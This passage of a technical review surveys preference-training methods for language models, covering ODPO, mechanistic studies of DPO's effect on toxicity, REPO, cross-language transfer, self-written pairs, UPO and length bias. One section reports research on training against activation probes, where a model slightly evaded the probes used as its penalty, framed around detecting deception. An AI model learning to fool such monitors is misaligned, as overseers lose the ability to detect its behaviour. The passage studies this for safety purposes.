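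Amini and colleagues describe the offset as a lead that the preferred output has to exceed, which is accurate only when the score gap is above 1. The logarithm of a smaller gap is negative, so ODPO then requires less of the pair than DPO does. With a gap of 0.05, the pair reaches a weight of 0.5 only if the preferred output has fallen 3 behind in implicit reward. Scores between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so on these scores ODPO works by relaxing the requirement for near-ties rather than raising it for clear cases.

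The loss still falls as m grows, whatever the value of d, so ODPO has no more of a natural stopping point than DPO when a scorer's labels never vary. Unlike DPO, ODPO also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the initial weights for gaps of 0.05 and 0.85 to 0.33 and 0.89.

For sentiment, Amini and colleagues use a reward from 0 to 2. A text classified as negative gets 1 minus the probability of negative sentiment, and one classified as positive gets 1 plus the probability of positive sentiment. The rewards for a positive and a negative review therefore differ by at least 1, which makes the offset positive. The rewards for two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, which makes the offset negative.

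For toxicity, the paper names the classifier but doesn't state the scale of the reward. If the reward is a probability, no gap exceeds 1 and no offset is positive. If it is the classifier's raw logit, as in Hugging Face's PPO example with the same classifier, gaps above 1 could be common. The values 0.048 and 0.46 in the table apply only if the reward is a probability.

### The toxicity and sentiment runs

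For the toxicity experiment, Amini and colleagues used only prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 and trained models with DPO and ODPO on 8,000, 9,000 or 10,000 of the resulting GPT-Neo 2.7B pairs. They used six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5 and tested the models on 256 other prompts.

With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity at any β, while ODPO cut it by almost half and accounted for every point on the reward–KL frontier. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO, which accounted for 57% of the frontier points.

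Near-ties could explain DPO's failure. If nine pairs in ten have a gap of 0.01 and the tenth has a gap of 0.85, the large-gap pairs start with 10% of the total weight under DPO and 84% under ODPO. ODPO's weights are smaller overall, but the optimisers commonly used for language models rescale their updates, so this need not slow training. Dropping small-gap pairs before ordinary DPO might help similarly, but Amini and colleagues didn't test that.

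The effect of the number of pairs is less certain. Another 1,000 pairs of the same kind can't contain much new information, yet adding them moved DPO from almost no effect to a result near ODPO's. Longer training or chance may have caused the change. The sentiment runs, on GPT-2 Large and film reviews, also suggest that the amount of training mattered a lot. The figures below are for β = 0.5, and the reward is the average probability of positive sentiment.

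| Pairs | DPO reward | DPO KL divergence | ODPO reward | ODPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 4.13 | 0.87 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 32.3 | 0.89 | 18.7 |

ODPO had a higher reward at a lower divergence each time. Across all values of β, it accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the frontier points at the three sizes. But with β unchanged, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the divergence by more than fifty for both methods. The models were evidently still changing when training stopped, so these runs show which method was ahead at a given point but not where either would converge.

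The choice of a logarithm also mattered. With 5,000 sentiment pairs, ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, but it needed a divergence of about 1 when Amini and colleagues used the unscaled gap as the offset. This is a little surprising, because the best model's lead in implicit reward equals the unscaled gap. The reason may be that, with an unscaled offset, pairs with gaps of 0.05 and 0.85 initially get weights of 0.51 and 0.70, so near-ties keep most of their influence. Both versions beat DPO, as did a third that used the difference between the logarithms of the two rewards.

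On a summarisation task, the gaps came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4 compared ODPO directly with DPO on 100 posts, ODPO's win rate ranged from 48% to 62% across five sampling temperatures. Only the 62% result is clearly distinguishable from chance.

None of these experiments compares pairs with PPO. DPO and ODPO trained offline on the same pairs from the same scorer and differed only in whether the loss included the score gap. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the gap, and including it helped a lot on toxicity. REBEL trains the model to match the gap exactly, and it never clearly beat DPO on chat or programming. ODPO instead uses the gap to decide which pairs to emphasize, which may help most when nearly all the pairs have close scores.

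### What DPO changes inside the model

If near-ties are the problem, ordinary DPO should work well on pairs with a reliably large gap. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built a dataset of such pairs to study how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They prompted the model with sentences from Wikipedia and used its ordinary continuations as the preferred outputs. To produce the rejected outputs, they steered the same model towards toxic language with PPLM, which uses a classifier to shift a model's internal activity as it writes. They could therefore label each text by how they had produced it, without comparing scores.

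The dataset has 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts marked in RealToxicityPrompts as especially likely to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.208. In the ODPO paper, DPO barely reduced toxicity with 9,000 pairs of ordinary samples. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that the content of the pairs matters more than their number.

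Lee and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. A language model carries a list of numbers, or vector, for each token through its layers, and each layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose contribution is a sum over its neurons:

> MLP output = Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = f( kᵢ · x )

Here x is the token's current vector. The *key vector* kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and the function f turns the match between x and kᵢ into an activation mᵢ. The neuron then adds its *value vector* vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 of these neurons each, or about 98,000 in total.

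Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons involved in toxicity by training a *probe*, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input instead of its text. They trained it on the Jigsaw comments, and it identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal space. The researchers selected the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with that direction and found that individual vectors promoted recognisable kinds of language, such as swearing, insults to someone's intelligence, or sexual terms.

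These directions affect what the model writes. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. Lee and colleagues chose the size of each subtraction to keep perplexity about the same as after DPO.

DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers together shifted the token vectors, which then matched those neurons' keys less closely.

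Much of this shift came from neurons that were barely active. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. DPO moved the value vectors of many such neurons in the opposite direction to the overall shift, but their negative activations reversed the sign, so these changes added to the shift. Each neuron contributed very little, which left the model's ordinary behaviour mostly intact. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty encourages these small, widespread changes.

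They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's capacity for toxic language instead of removing it. To test this, they slightly edited a few of the trained model's weights, and toxicity returned to 0.458, close to its level before DPO. A low toxicity score after DPO is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave after further changes to its weights.

### A more distributed account

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction the toxic neurons account for. They trained four models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, this patch should reproduce it. The scores below come from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on the same 1,199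 prompts.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Patch to the 256 most toxic neurons | Patch to all neurons that reduced toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards toxicity accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama, and 2% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues' explanation based on a few toxic neurons works best in GPT-2 Medium, the model they developed it on, but even there it accounts for only a minor part of the effect.

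Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes activations across the whole network. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less in the toxic direction after training, and the rest contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Activations fell in the groups that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away from it. DPO therefore promotes "anti-toxic" directions as well as suppressing toxic ones.

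Patching all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and had a larger effect than DPO in the other two models. A large effect is expected, because the four groups contain over half of all neurons and Yang and colleagues selected them for having reduced toxicity. The patch also leaves out every neuron that increased toxicity, so it is not surprising that its effect sometimes exceeds DPO's. The result supports a distributed explanation, but it doesn't show that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

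The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is also fairly narrow. Both papers find that the weights hardly change and that many small shifts add up. They differ over whether those shifts work mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. The evidence that DPO leaves the model's capacity for toxic output in place holds either way.

Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training, by adjusting activations according to whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from the probe's direction. This requires a probe but no preference pairs. At one setting, toxicity matched DPO's in Llama and was lower in the other three models, with lower perplexity in all four. However, the outputs overlapped less with the true continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In Llama, the score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, but only to 0.221 after DPO.

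### English pairs and other languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained six multilingual or mainly English models on the same pairs, all in English. It tested the models in 17 languages with RTP-LX, a collection of about 1,000 prompts that professionals translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote for a particular culture. The table gives the toxicity probability averaged over languages, again with 25 continuations per prompt and Perspective as the scorer.

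| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Toxicity fell substantially in every model, even though the fine-tuning data contained no examples in the other languages. This outcome had been uncertain because earlier studies had found that training models in English to refuse malicious instructions carries over poorly to other languages.

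The two smallest models improved most, but this probably reflects how Li and colleagues trained them. They updated all the weights of the small models, but for the larger ones they trained only added weights, which made up less than 2% of the total. They found a similar trade-off with the learning rate, as larger updates reduced toxicity further but also made the text less fluent.

Perplexity rose by between 13% and 37%. Most of the larger models also wrote less varied text. In Aya-23, the share of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 78% to 66%, although BLOOM showed no such loss. BLOOM 7.1B was the only model tested for general ability, and its scores on three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by less than a point.

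To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the toxic neurons in mGPT and found that toxic prompts in different languages activate the same neurons, whose value vectors promote toxic words in several languages. English training that lowers such a neuron's activation should therefore lower it in the other languages too. But if the toxic neurons account for as little of DPO's effect as Yang and colleagues report, this can explain only part of the transfer. Other directions shared across languages could transfer in the same way.

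In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech after training on English pairs. Li and colleagues tested how well each model's internal vectors match an English sentence to its translation, and found that toxicity fell more in languages with better matching. A developer could use this test to predict where English pairs will be less effective before collecting data in another language.

### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

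If DPO leaves toxic representations in place, another loss might remove them using the same pairs. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, propose a method called REPO that tries to do this. A small extra network, the *discriminator*, reads the language model's internal vector at each token and guesses whether the token came from the toxic or the harmless continuation. The language model learns to make that guess fail. Its objective is to minimise

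> α · (drift from the reference model on harmless text) − (1 − α) · (the discriminator's error)

The first term, a KL divergence at each token, stops the model from ruining all its representations to make the discriminator fail. Here α sets the weight between the two aims and is unrelated to the α in ODPO. The next-token probabilities depend on the vector that reaches the final layer. If toxic and harmless text produced the same vectors there, the model would continue both in the same way, and toxic text would no longer lead to more toxic text.

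REPO, DPO and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a related method that also works on output probabilities, all used Lee and colleagues' pairs for training. The figures are average Perspective scores on prompts from the paired dataset and from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, paired data | GPT-2 Medium, RTP | Gemma 2B, paired data | Gemma 2B, RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.208 | 0.486 |
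| DPO | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.146 | 0.244 |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.439 |
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.215 |

DPO is a strong baseline for reducing toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, it achieved 94% of REPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium and 89% in Gemma. NPO worked just as well in GPT-2 but was almost useless in Gemma, so a method that works in one small model may not work in another. Neither DPO nor REPO lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

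Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' stronger claim is that REPO's improvement lasts. They tried several ways of bringing the toxic behaviour back, and models trained with REPO generally resisted them better than those trained with DPO or NPO. This would make sense if REPO removes more of the underlying representation, but methods the paper didn't test might still bring the behaviour back.

REPO's internal changes were mainly in the model's later layers and at the toxic words, while DPO's were smaller and spread over more words and layers. All the methods changed activations most in the neurons that point strongly towards or away from toxicity and least in those that point neither way. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO also acts on anti-toxic neurons, but it suggests that the changes depend on a neuron's orientation and are not spread completely evenly.

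In an ablation on GPT-2 Small, training only on the harmless half of each pair lowered the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.512 to 0.445, while REPO, which uses both halves, lowered it to 0.191. This suggests that the rejected half contributes much of the reduction. Filtering out toxic examples also had a weak effect in Meng and colleagues' runs.

### Labels from the model's own activations

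A probe can also replace the text classifier as the scorer. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* with Gemma 3 1B, a base model without safety training. In the long term, they are interested in behaviour such as deception, which may be easier to detect in a model's activations than in its text. Training against a probe could teach the model to evade it, so they also measured whether probes could still detect toxicity afterwards.

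For DPO, the model generated five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The response scored least toxic became the preferred output, and the one scored most toxic became the rejected output. Choosing the extremes of five produces fewer near-ties than drawing two responses at random. Depending on the run, the scorer was a text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes. Each probe was trained on 500 labelled responses and used the average activation at one layer as input.

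Their supervised method has no pairs. The model learns to predict the toxic comments themselves, as it might if a developer wanted the information in an unfiltered collection of text. The loss adds the probe's estimated probability of toxicity as a penalty:

> prediction loss + λ · (toxicity probability from the probe)

In the supervised version, gradients pass through the probe to the model's weights, so training can directly change whatever the probe measures. DPO uses the probe only to choose between finished responses, and its loss does not include the probe.

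A text classifier checked the responses to 100 test comments, and the table gives the share it marked as toxic. Detection again runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). *Held-out* probes were fitted to the original model's activations but not used in the training, and *new* probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | Detection by the training probes | Detection by held-out probes | Detection by new probes |
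|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model wrote toxic responses 22% or 23% of the time. All three DPO runs lowered this rate. Supervised training on toxic comments raised it, and the probe penalty prevented only a little of the increase. With 100 test comments, the differences among the DPO runs are too small to rank the scorers. The test classifier also labelled the pairs in the first run, which gives that run an advantage.

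The contrast is sharper in how well probes could still detect toxicity after training. After DPO on probe-labelled pairs, the probes still worked well, and better than after DPO on pairs labelled by the text classifier. In the supervised runs, the probes used in the penalty lost some accuracy, which suggests that the model slightly evaded them, but new probes did about as well as after plain fine-tuning.

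Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features that separate preferred from rejected responses. A simpler explanation for why the model didn't evade the probe is that DPO never directly optimizes the probe's output. Neither idea fully explains why text-classifier labels damaged detection. Wehner and Fritz also conclude that training new probes restores accuracy, but in that run the new probes did worse than the held-out ones. They ran each condition only once and call the measurements noisy, so the pattern needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

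### Pairs that the model writes itself

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) keeps DPO's loss but changes the source of the pairs. It reports that instruction-trained models recognise toxic text much better than they avoid writing it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct distinguished toxic from harmless ToxiGen sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on the same detection scale, but Perspective marked 39.5% of its continuations of ToxiGen prompts as toxic.

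Their method, self-reflective detoxification, uses the first ability to correct the second:

1. The model writes freely, then reviews its own outputs and lists the words or phrases that most often signal toxicity.
2. It continues a set of prompts, and the program checks each new word against the list.
3. If a word matches, the model judges whether the whole sentence is toxic.
4. If so, the model rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. The original becomes the rejected output and the rewrite the preferred one.

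The word list saves computation because the model has to judge a sentence only when a listed word appears. With 6,000 prompts, a list of 50 words gave the best balance between computation and results. Shorter lists missed more toxic sentences and produced fewer pairs.

Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with two existing datasets, the human rewrites in ParaDetox and the ChatGPT rewrites used for DetoxLLM. The figures show how often Perspective marked the outputs for 4,000 ToxiGen prompts as toxic.

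| Model | Before training | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The model's own pairs gave the lowest toxicity every time, but they came from 20,000 other ToxiGen prompts and so matched the test, whereas the other two datasets contain different kinds of text. A fairer comparison used the same 6,000 prompts for the model's own pairs and for pairs from CMD, an automatic method that finds toxic passages with outside tools and has another language model rewrite them. Llama 3.2 3B wrote toxic text 26.8% of the time before training, 14.4% after training on CMD's pairs, and 11.4% after training on its own. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from having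 suitable pairs at all, and a smaller part from having the model write them.

Self-written pairs have a plausible advantage for DPO. In the programming experiments, DPO failed when the model would hardly ever write the preferred programs. A model is more likely to produce text like its own rewrites. The MMLU results are consistent with this, since Qwen's score rose from 60.5% to 63.2% with its own pairs but fell to about 58% with either outside dataset. Perplexity still rose in three of the four models trained on their own pairs. Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 4.8, a larger increase than with either outside dataset, so its own rewrites did not keep it closest to its original style in every respect.

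## When people's preferences differ from the measured attribute

A person who compares two whole answers weighs many things, and toxicity or reading level may be a small part of the judgement. The preferred answer can therefore be worse on the attribute a developer wants to improve. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) measured how often this happens in a mixture of three public preference datasets for chat assistants. A toxicity classifier rated the preferred answer as less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs, and a readability formula rated it as harder to read in 54.1%.

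Training on preference pairs can move an attribute the wrong way. Across five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, DPO raised the average reading level of the answers from US school grade 7.6 to grade 8.7. A developer who wants simpler text has to add reading level to the training signal.

### A preference loss with a reward added

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), from Badrinath and colleagues, keeps a preference loss for general quality and adds a second loss based on attribute scores. Like DPO, it trains offline. They called it Hybrid Preference Optimization in the first version of their paper.

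1. A formula estimates each answer's school grade and converts it to a readability reward. Grade 4 or below earns 1, grade 9 or above earns 0, and grade 6.5 earns 0.5.
2. A classifier estimates the probability of six kinds of unsafe content, including insults, threats and obscenity, which gives a safety reward. The total reward R is 0.95 times the safety reward plus 0.05 times the readability reward.
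3. A small value network predicts R from the prompt, and the answer's advantage A is R minus this prediction.
4. The preference loss is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that labels each answer as good or bad by itself, so it needs no pairs.
5. The added loss trains the model to imitate every answer in the dataset, with more weight on those that have a higher advantage:

> −exp( A/2 ) · log π(y|x)

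The code averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens and multiplies this loss by 0.5 before adding it to KTO's.

The safety reward, as printed in the first version of the paper, contains an error. The formula subtracts each of the six probabilities from 1 and takes the maximum, so only the least likely kind of unsafe content counts. An answer with a 90% probability of being an insult and a 1% probability of being a threat would earn at least 0.99. The revised version subtracts the largest probability from 1, which gives that answer at most 0.10. The revised formula is the sensible one, but the correction doesn't show which formula the original experiments used.

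### What the added reward achieved

For the general quality test, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the answers people had preferred in the dataset. It was instructed to choose the safer and more helpful answer that wasn't unnecessarily long. The safety test used the tenth of prompts most likely to provoke unsafe answers. An answer counted as a violation if the classifier gave it a higher probability than the dataset's preferred answer for one of the six kinds of content. The figures are averages over the five models.

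| Method | Training signal | Quality: comparisons won | Safety violations | Readability reward | School grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 | 7.60 |
| DPO | Preferences | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 | 8.68 |
| KTO | Preferences | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 | 9.09 |
| Offline PPO | Preferences | 31.7% | 36.6% | 0.40 | 8.14 |
| MODPO | Preferences and attributes | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 | 8.71 |
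| Offline PPO with attributes | Preferences and attributes | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.41 | 8.27 |
| UPO | Preferences and attributes | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 | 7.46 |

(MODPO, or multi-objective DPO, puts the attribute reward inside DPO's loss. Offline PPO trains on the fixed dataset, with one reward value for preferred answers and another for rejected ones.)

UPO had the fewest violations and the simplest text, and its quality score was about the same as offline PPO's. The first version of the paper reported a quality score of 31.6% instead of 32.3%, which doesn't change that comparison.

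DPO, KTO and plain offline PPO received no information about the attributes, so their poor attribute scores aren't evidence that they optimise attributes badly. The versions that received the attribute reward are a better test. Adding it to offline PPO changed almost nothing on average, and adding it to DPO, as MODPO does, reduced violations by only 3.4 points and did not change readability. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that the safety signal was too sparse, because less than 5% of the training answers were unsafe.

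UPO's improvement over KTO is much larger, but the attribute scores probably explain only part of it. The weight exp(A/2) varies little. If two answers to the same prompt differ by the full range of the readability reward, the simpler one gets only 2.5% more weight, because that reward counts for 0.05 of the total. For safety, the largest possible difference in weight is 61%. The added loss also never penalizes an answer, so it mostly trains the model to imitate the dataset.

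Imitation alone would explain much of the result on reading level. The starting model, which had only imitated examples, already wrote at grade 7.6. KTO raised this to 9.1, and UPO's imitation term may simply have prevented that increase. With all the attribute weight on readability, Llama 13B wrote at grade 7.0, compared with 7.3 at the usual 5% and 9.5 with KTO. Each UPO figure is uncertain by about a third of a grade. Raising the weight twentyfold therefore had a small effect at most, and most of the improvement over KTO was already present at 5%.

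UPO also produced fewer violations than the starting model (28.2% compared with 36.2%), so imitation explains the safety results less fully. Running UPO with the same reward for every answer, as a control, would separate the effect of imitation from that of the scores.

The violation measure counts any answer whose probability is more than 0.001 above that of the dataset's answer. If the dataset's answer was rated 0.001, an answer rated 0.003 counts the same as one rated 0.9. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the test scores, so any systematic error, such as a bias against a dialect, would affect both.

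The quality averages don't reflect a problem with answer length. On Pythia 6.9B, the typical answer from DPO or KTO was more than five times as long as the dataset's preferred answer, while answers from UPO and the starting model were about as long as the dataset's. Much of DPO's deficit comes from the three Pythia models, where it won 12% of comparisons. On the two Llama models, DPO won 38% and UPO won 45%.

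### Conflicts inside a pair

Badrinath and colleagues argue that methods based on pairs break down when the preference and the attribute disagree. Their main example is MODPO, whose loss follows from the same algebra as DPO's. Suppose the true objective is the preference reward plus w times the attribute reward R. Writing m again for the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward, the loss becomes

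> −log σ( m − w · [ R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) ] )

If the rejected answer is much better on the attribute, the expression inside the logistic function is already large, so the pair has almost no weight. The remaining weight still pushes the model toward the preferred answer, even though the combined objective may favour the rejected one.

This is a weakness with one label per pair, but labels sampled from a Bradley–Terry model would avoid it. Suppose people's preference reward is 1 higher for answer A, and the weighted attribute reward is 4 higher for answer B. The best model should then have B ahead by 3. A label for A has an initial weight of 0.018, which is the behaviour the paper criticises. But people would choose B 27% of the time, and each label for B has a weight of 0.98. With both kinds of label in the data, the push towards B is about 20 times as strong as the push towards A.

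MODPO therefore depends on seeing people disagree, as DPO does, and datasets with a single judgement per pair rarely show this.

The paper also claims, more broadly, that determining a complete ranking of outputs from pairs takes too many samples. Sorting n items by comparing them does take on the order of n log n comparisons, whereas n scores are enough to rank them directly. Ranking 1,000 answers takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, but only 1,000 scores.

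The number of comparisons needed for a complete ranking matters little for training language models, because nobody can score every output either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token answers. Ranking them all would take around 300 times as many labels as scoring them, but nobody could collect even 10⁹⁰ scores. Both methods rely on the model to generalise from a tiny sample, and the number of comparisons needed for a complete ranking doesn't show which kind of label generalises better.

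### How a slight preference for length grows

The most visible unintended effect of preference training is a change in response length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *A Long Way to Go*, using Llama 7B and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, and Stack uses votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD contains synthetic pairs in which a model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt designed to make it worse.

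They trained a reward model on each dataset and then used it for PPO. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted outputs by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. The last column gives the share of the gain that remained within these groups.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Reward gain at equal length |
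|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet PPO more than doubled output length. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

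The amplification happened mostly in the reward model. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and learned reward averaged 0.72, although the reward model predicted the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked its predictions on individual training pairs and found that its confidence was low on most of them. Where its confidence was high, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in the pairs it got badly wrong. Length is easy to detect, and people prefer the longer answer somewhat more often than not, so a reward model that learns little else about their preferences can come to rely on length.

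DPO's implicit reward can pick up the same pattern. The very long answers on Pythia are one example, and Matrenok and colleagues also found that the implicit rewards rose with length.

Longer answers may of course be better because they contain more information. To test how far length alone could go, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on the number of tokens:

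> reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models, simulating human judges, compared each method's outputs with the starting model's. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
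| PPO on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight ordinary answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did as well as the learned reward, within the uncertainty of a 500-prompt test, which casts doubt on whether the learned rewards captured much beyond length. But the simulated judges' bias toward long answers can't fully explain this result, because on WebGPT the length-only model won more often than the longest of eight samples, even though its answers were shorter.

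Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty encouraged the model to lengthen its answers by adding relevant detail instead of repeating itself. Repetitive text is unlikely under the reference model, so it increases the divergence much more than relevant detail does. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were weaker without the penalty, which fits this explanation.

### Charging for length

The direct remedy is to subtract a price for each token from the reward. Singhal and colleagues added this term to the learned reward during PPO:

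> (1 − length / N) · s

Here N is a maximum length and s is the recent standard deviation of the rewards, so each extra token lowers the reward by s/N. They also tried a KL penalty three times as strong, and a reward model trained on balanced pairs. To balance the data, they discarded pairs until the longer answer won half the time at every difference in length. The percentages below are win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means equal quality.

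| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 44% (72) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Balanced pairs | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |

The length penalty worked on only one dataset. On the other two, the reward didn't increase during training, and stricter penalties generally made the problem worse. If most of the available reward comes from length, penalizing length removes most of what PPO could have learned.

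Balancing the pairs worked well on Stack, where the model wrote shorter answers than before training and still beat standard PPO. This is probably because technical answers have other recognisable signs of quality that a reward model can learn. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD, its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, so balancing the labels doesn't reliably remove the length bias from the reward.

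DPO can include the same price. Setting the attribute reward in MODPO's loss to minus the length gives

> −log σ( m + w · [ length of y⁺ − length of y⁻ ] )

Park, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn proposed this loss in 2024 in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If w is 0.01 per token, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 when the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 when it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.5 in DPO. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, and even WebGPT, Stack and RLCD contain many of these.

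If the penalty per token is the same, this loss and PPO's linear penalty have the same best model whenever the conditions for DPO to match reward maximisation hold. They differ in practical difficulty because, unlike PPO, the DPO version doesn't need a learned reward, or an increase in that reward to get training started. Park and colleagues tested it on summarisation and dialogue and reported improvements of up to 20% in win rate after controlling for length. They used different models, data and judges from Singhal and colleagues, so their results can't be used to rank the two methods.

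DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a longer answer contributes more terms and can affect the loss more. *Length Desensitization in Directed Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces this effect by giving less weight to the tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. The paper reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's.

None of these methods can determine how heavily to penalize length. If people prefer long answers because they are more complete, a large penalty will make the model leave out useful material. Badrinath and colleagues treated the size of the penalty as a design choice and trained Llama 13B with many combinations of weights for safety, readability and brevity. UPO achieved better combinations of the three than DRO-V, another offline method trained on the same rewards. Simpler answers tended to be shorter, so a developer who wants both may have to give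 up less than the separate weights suggest.

### Asking people for ratings or comparisons

People can also supply scores themselves. A developer who pays for human judgement has to decide whether to ask people to rate each answer or choose between two.

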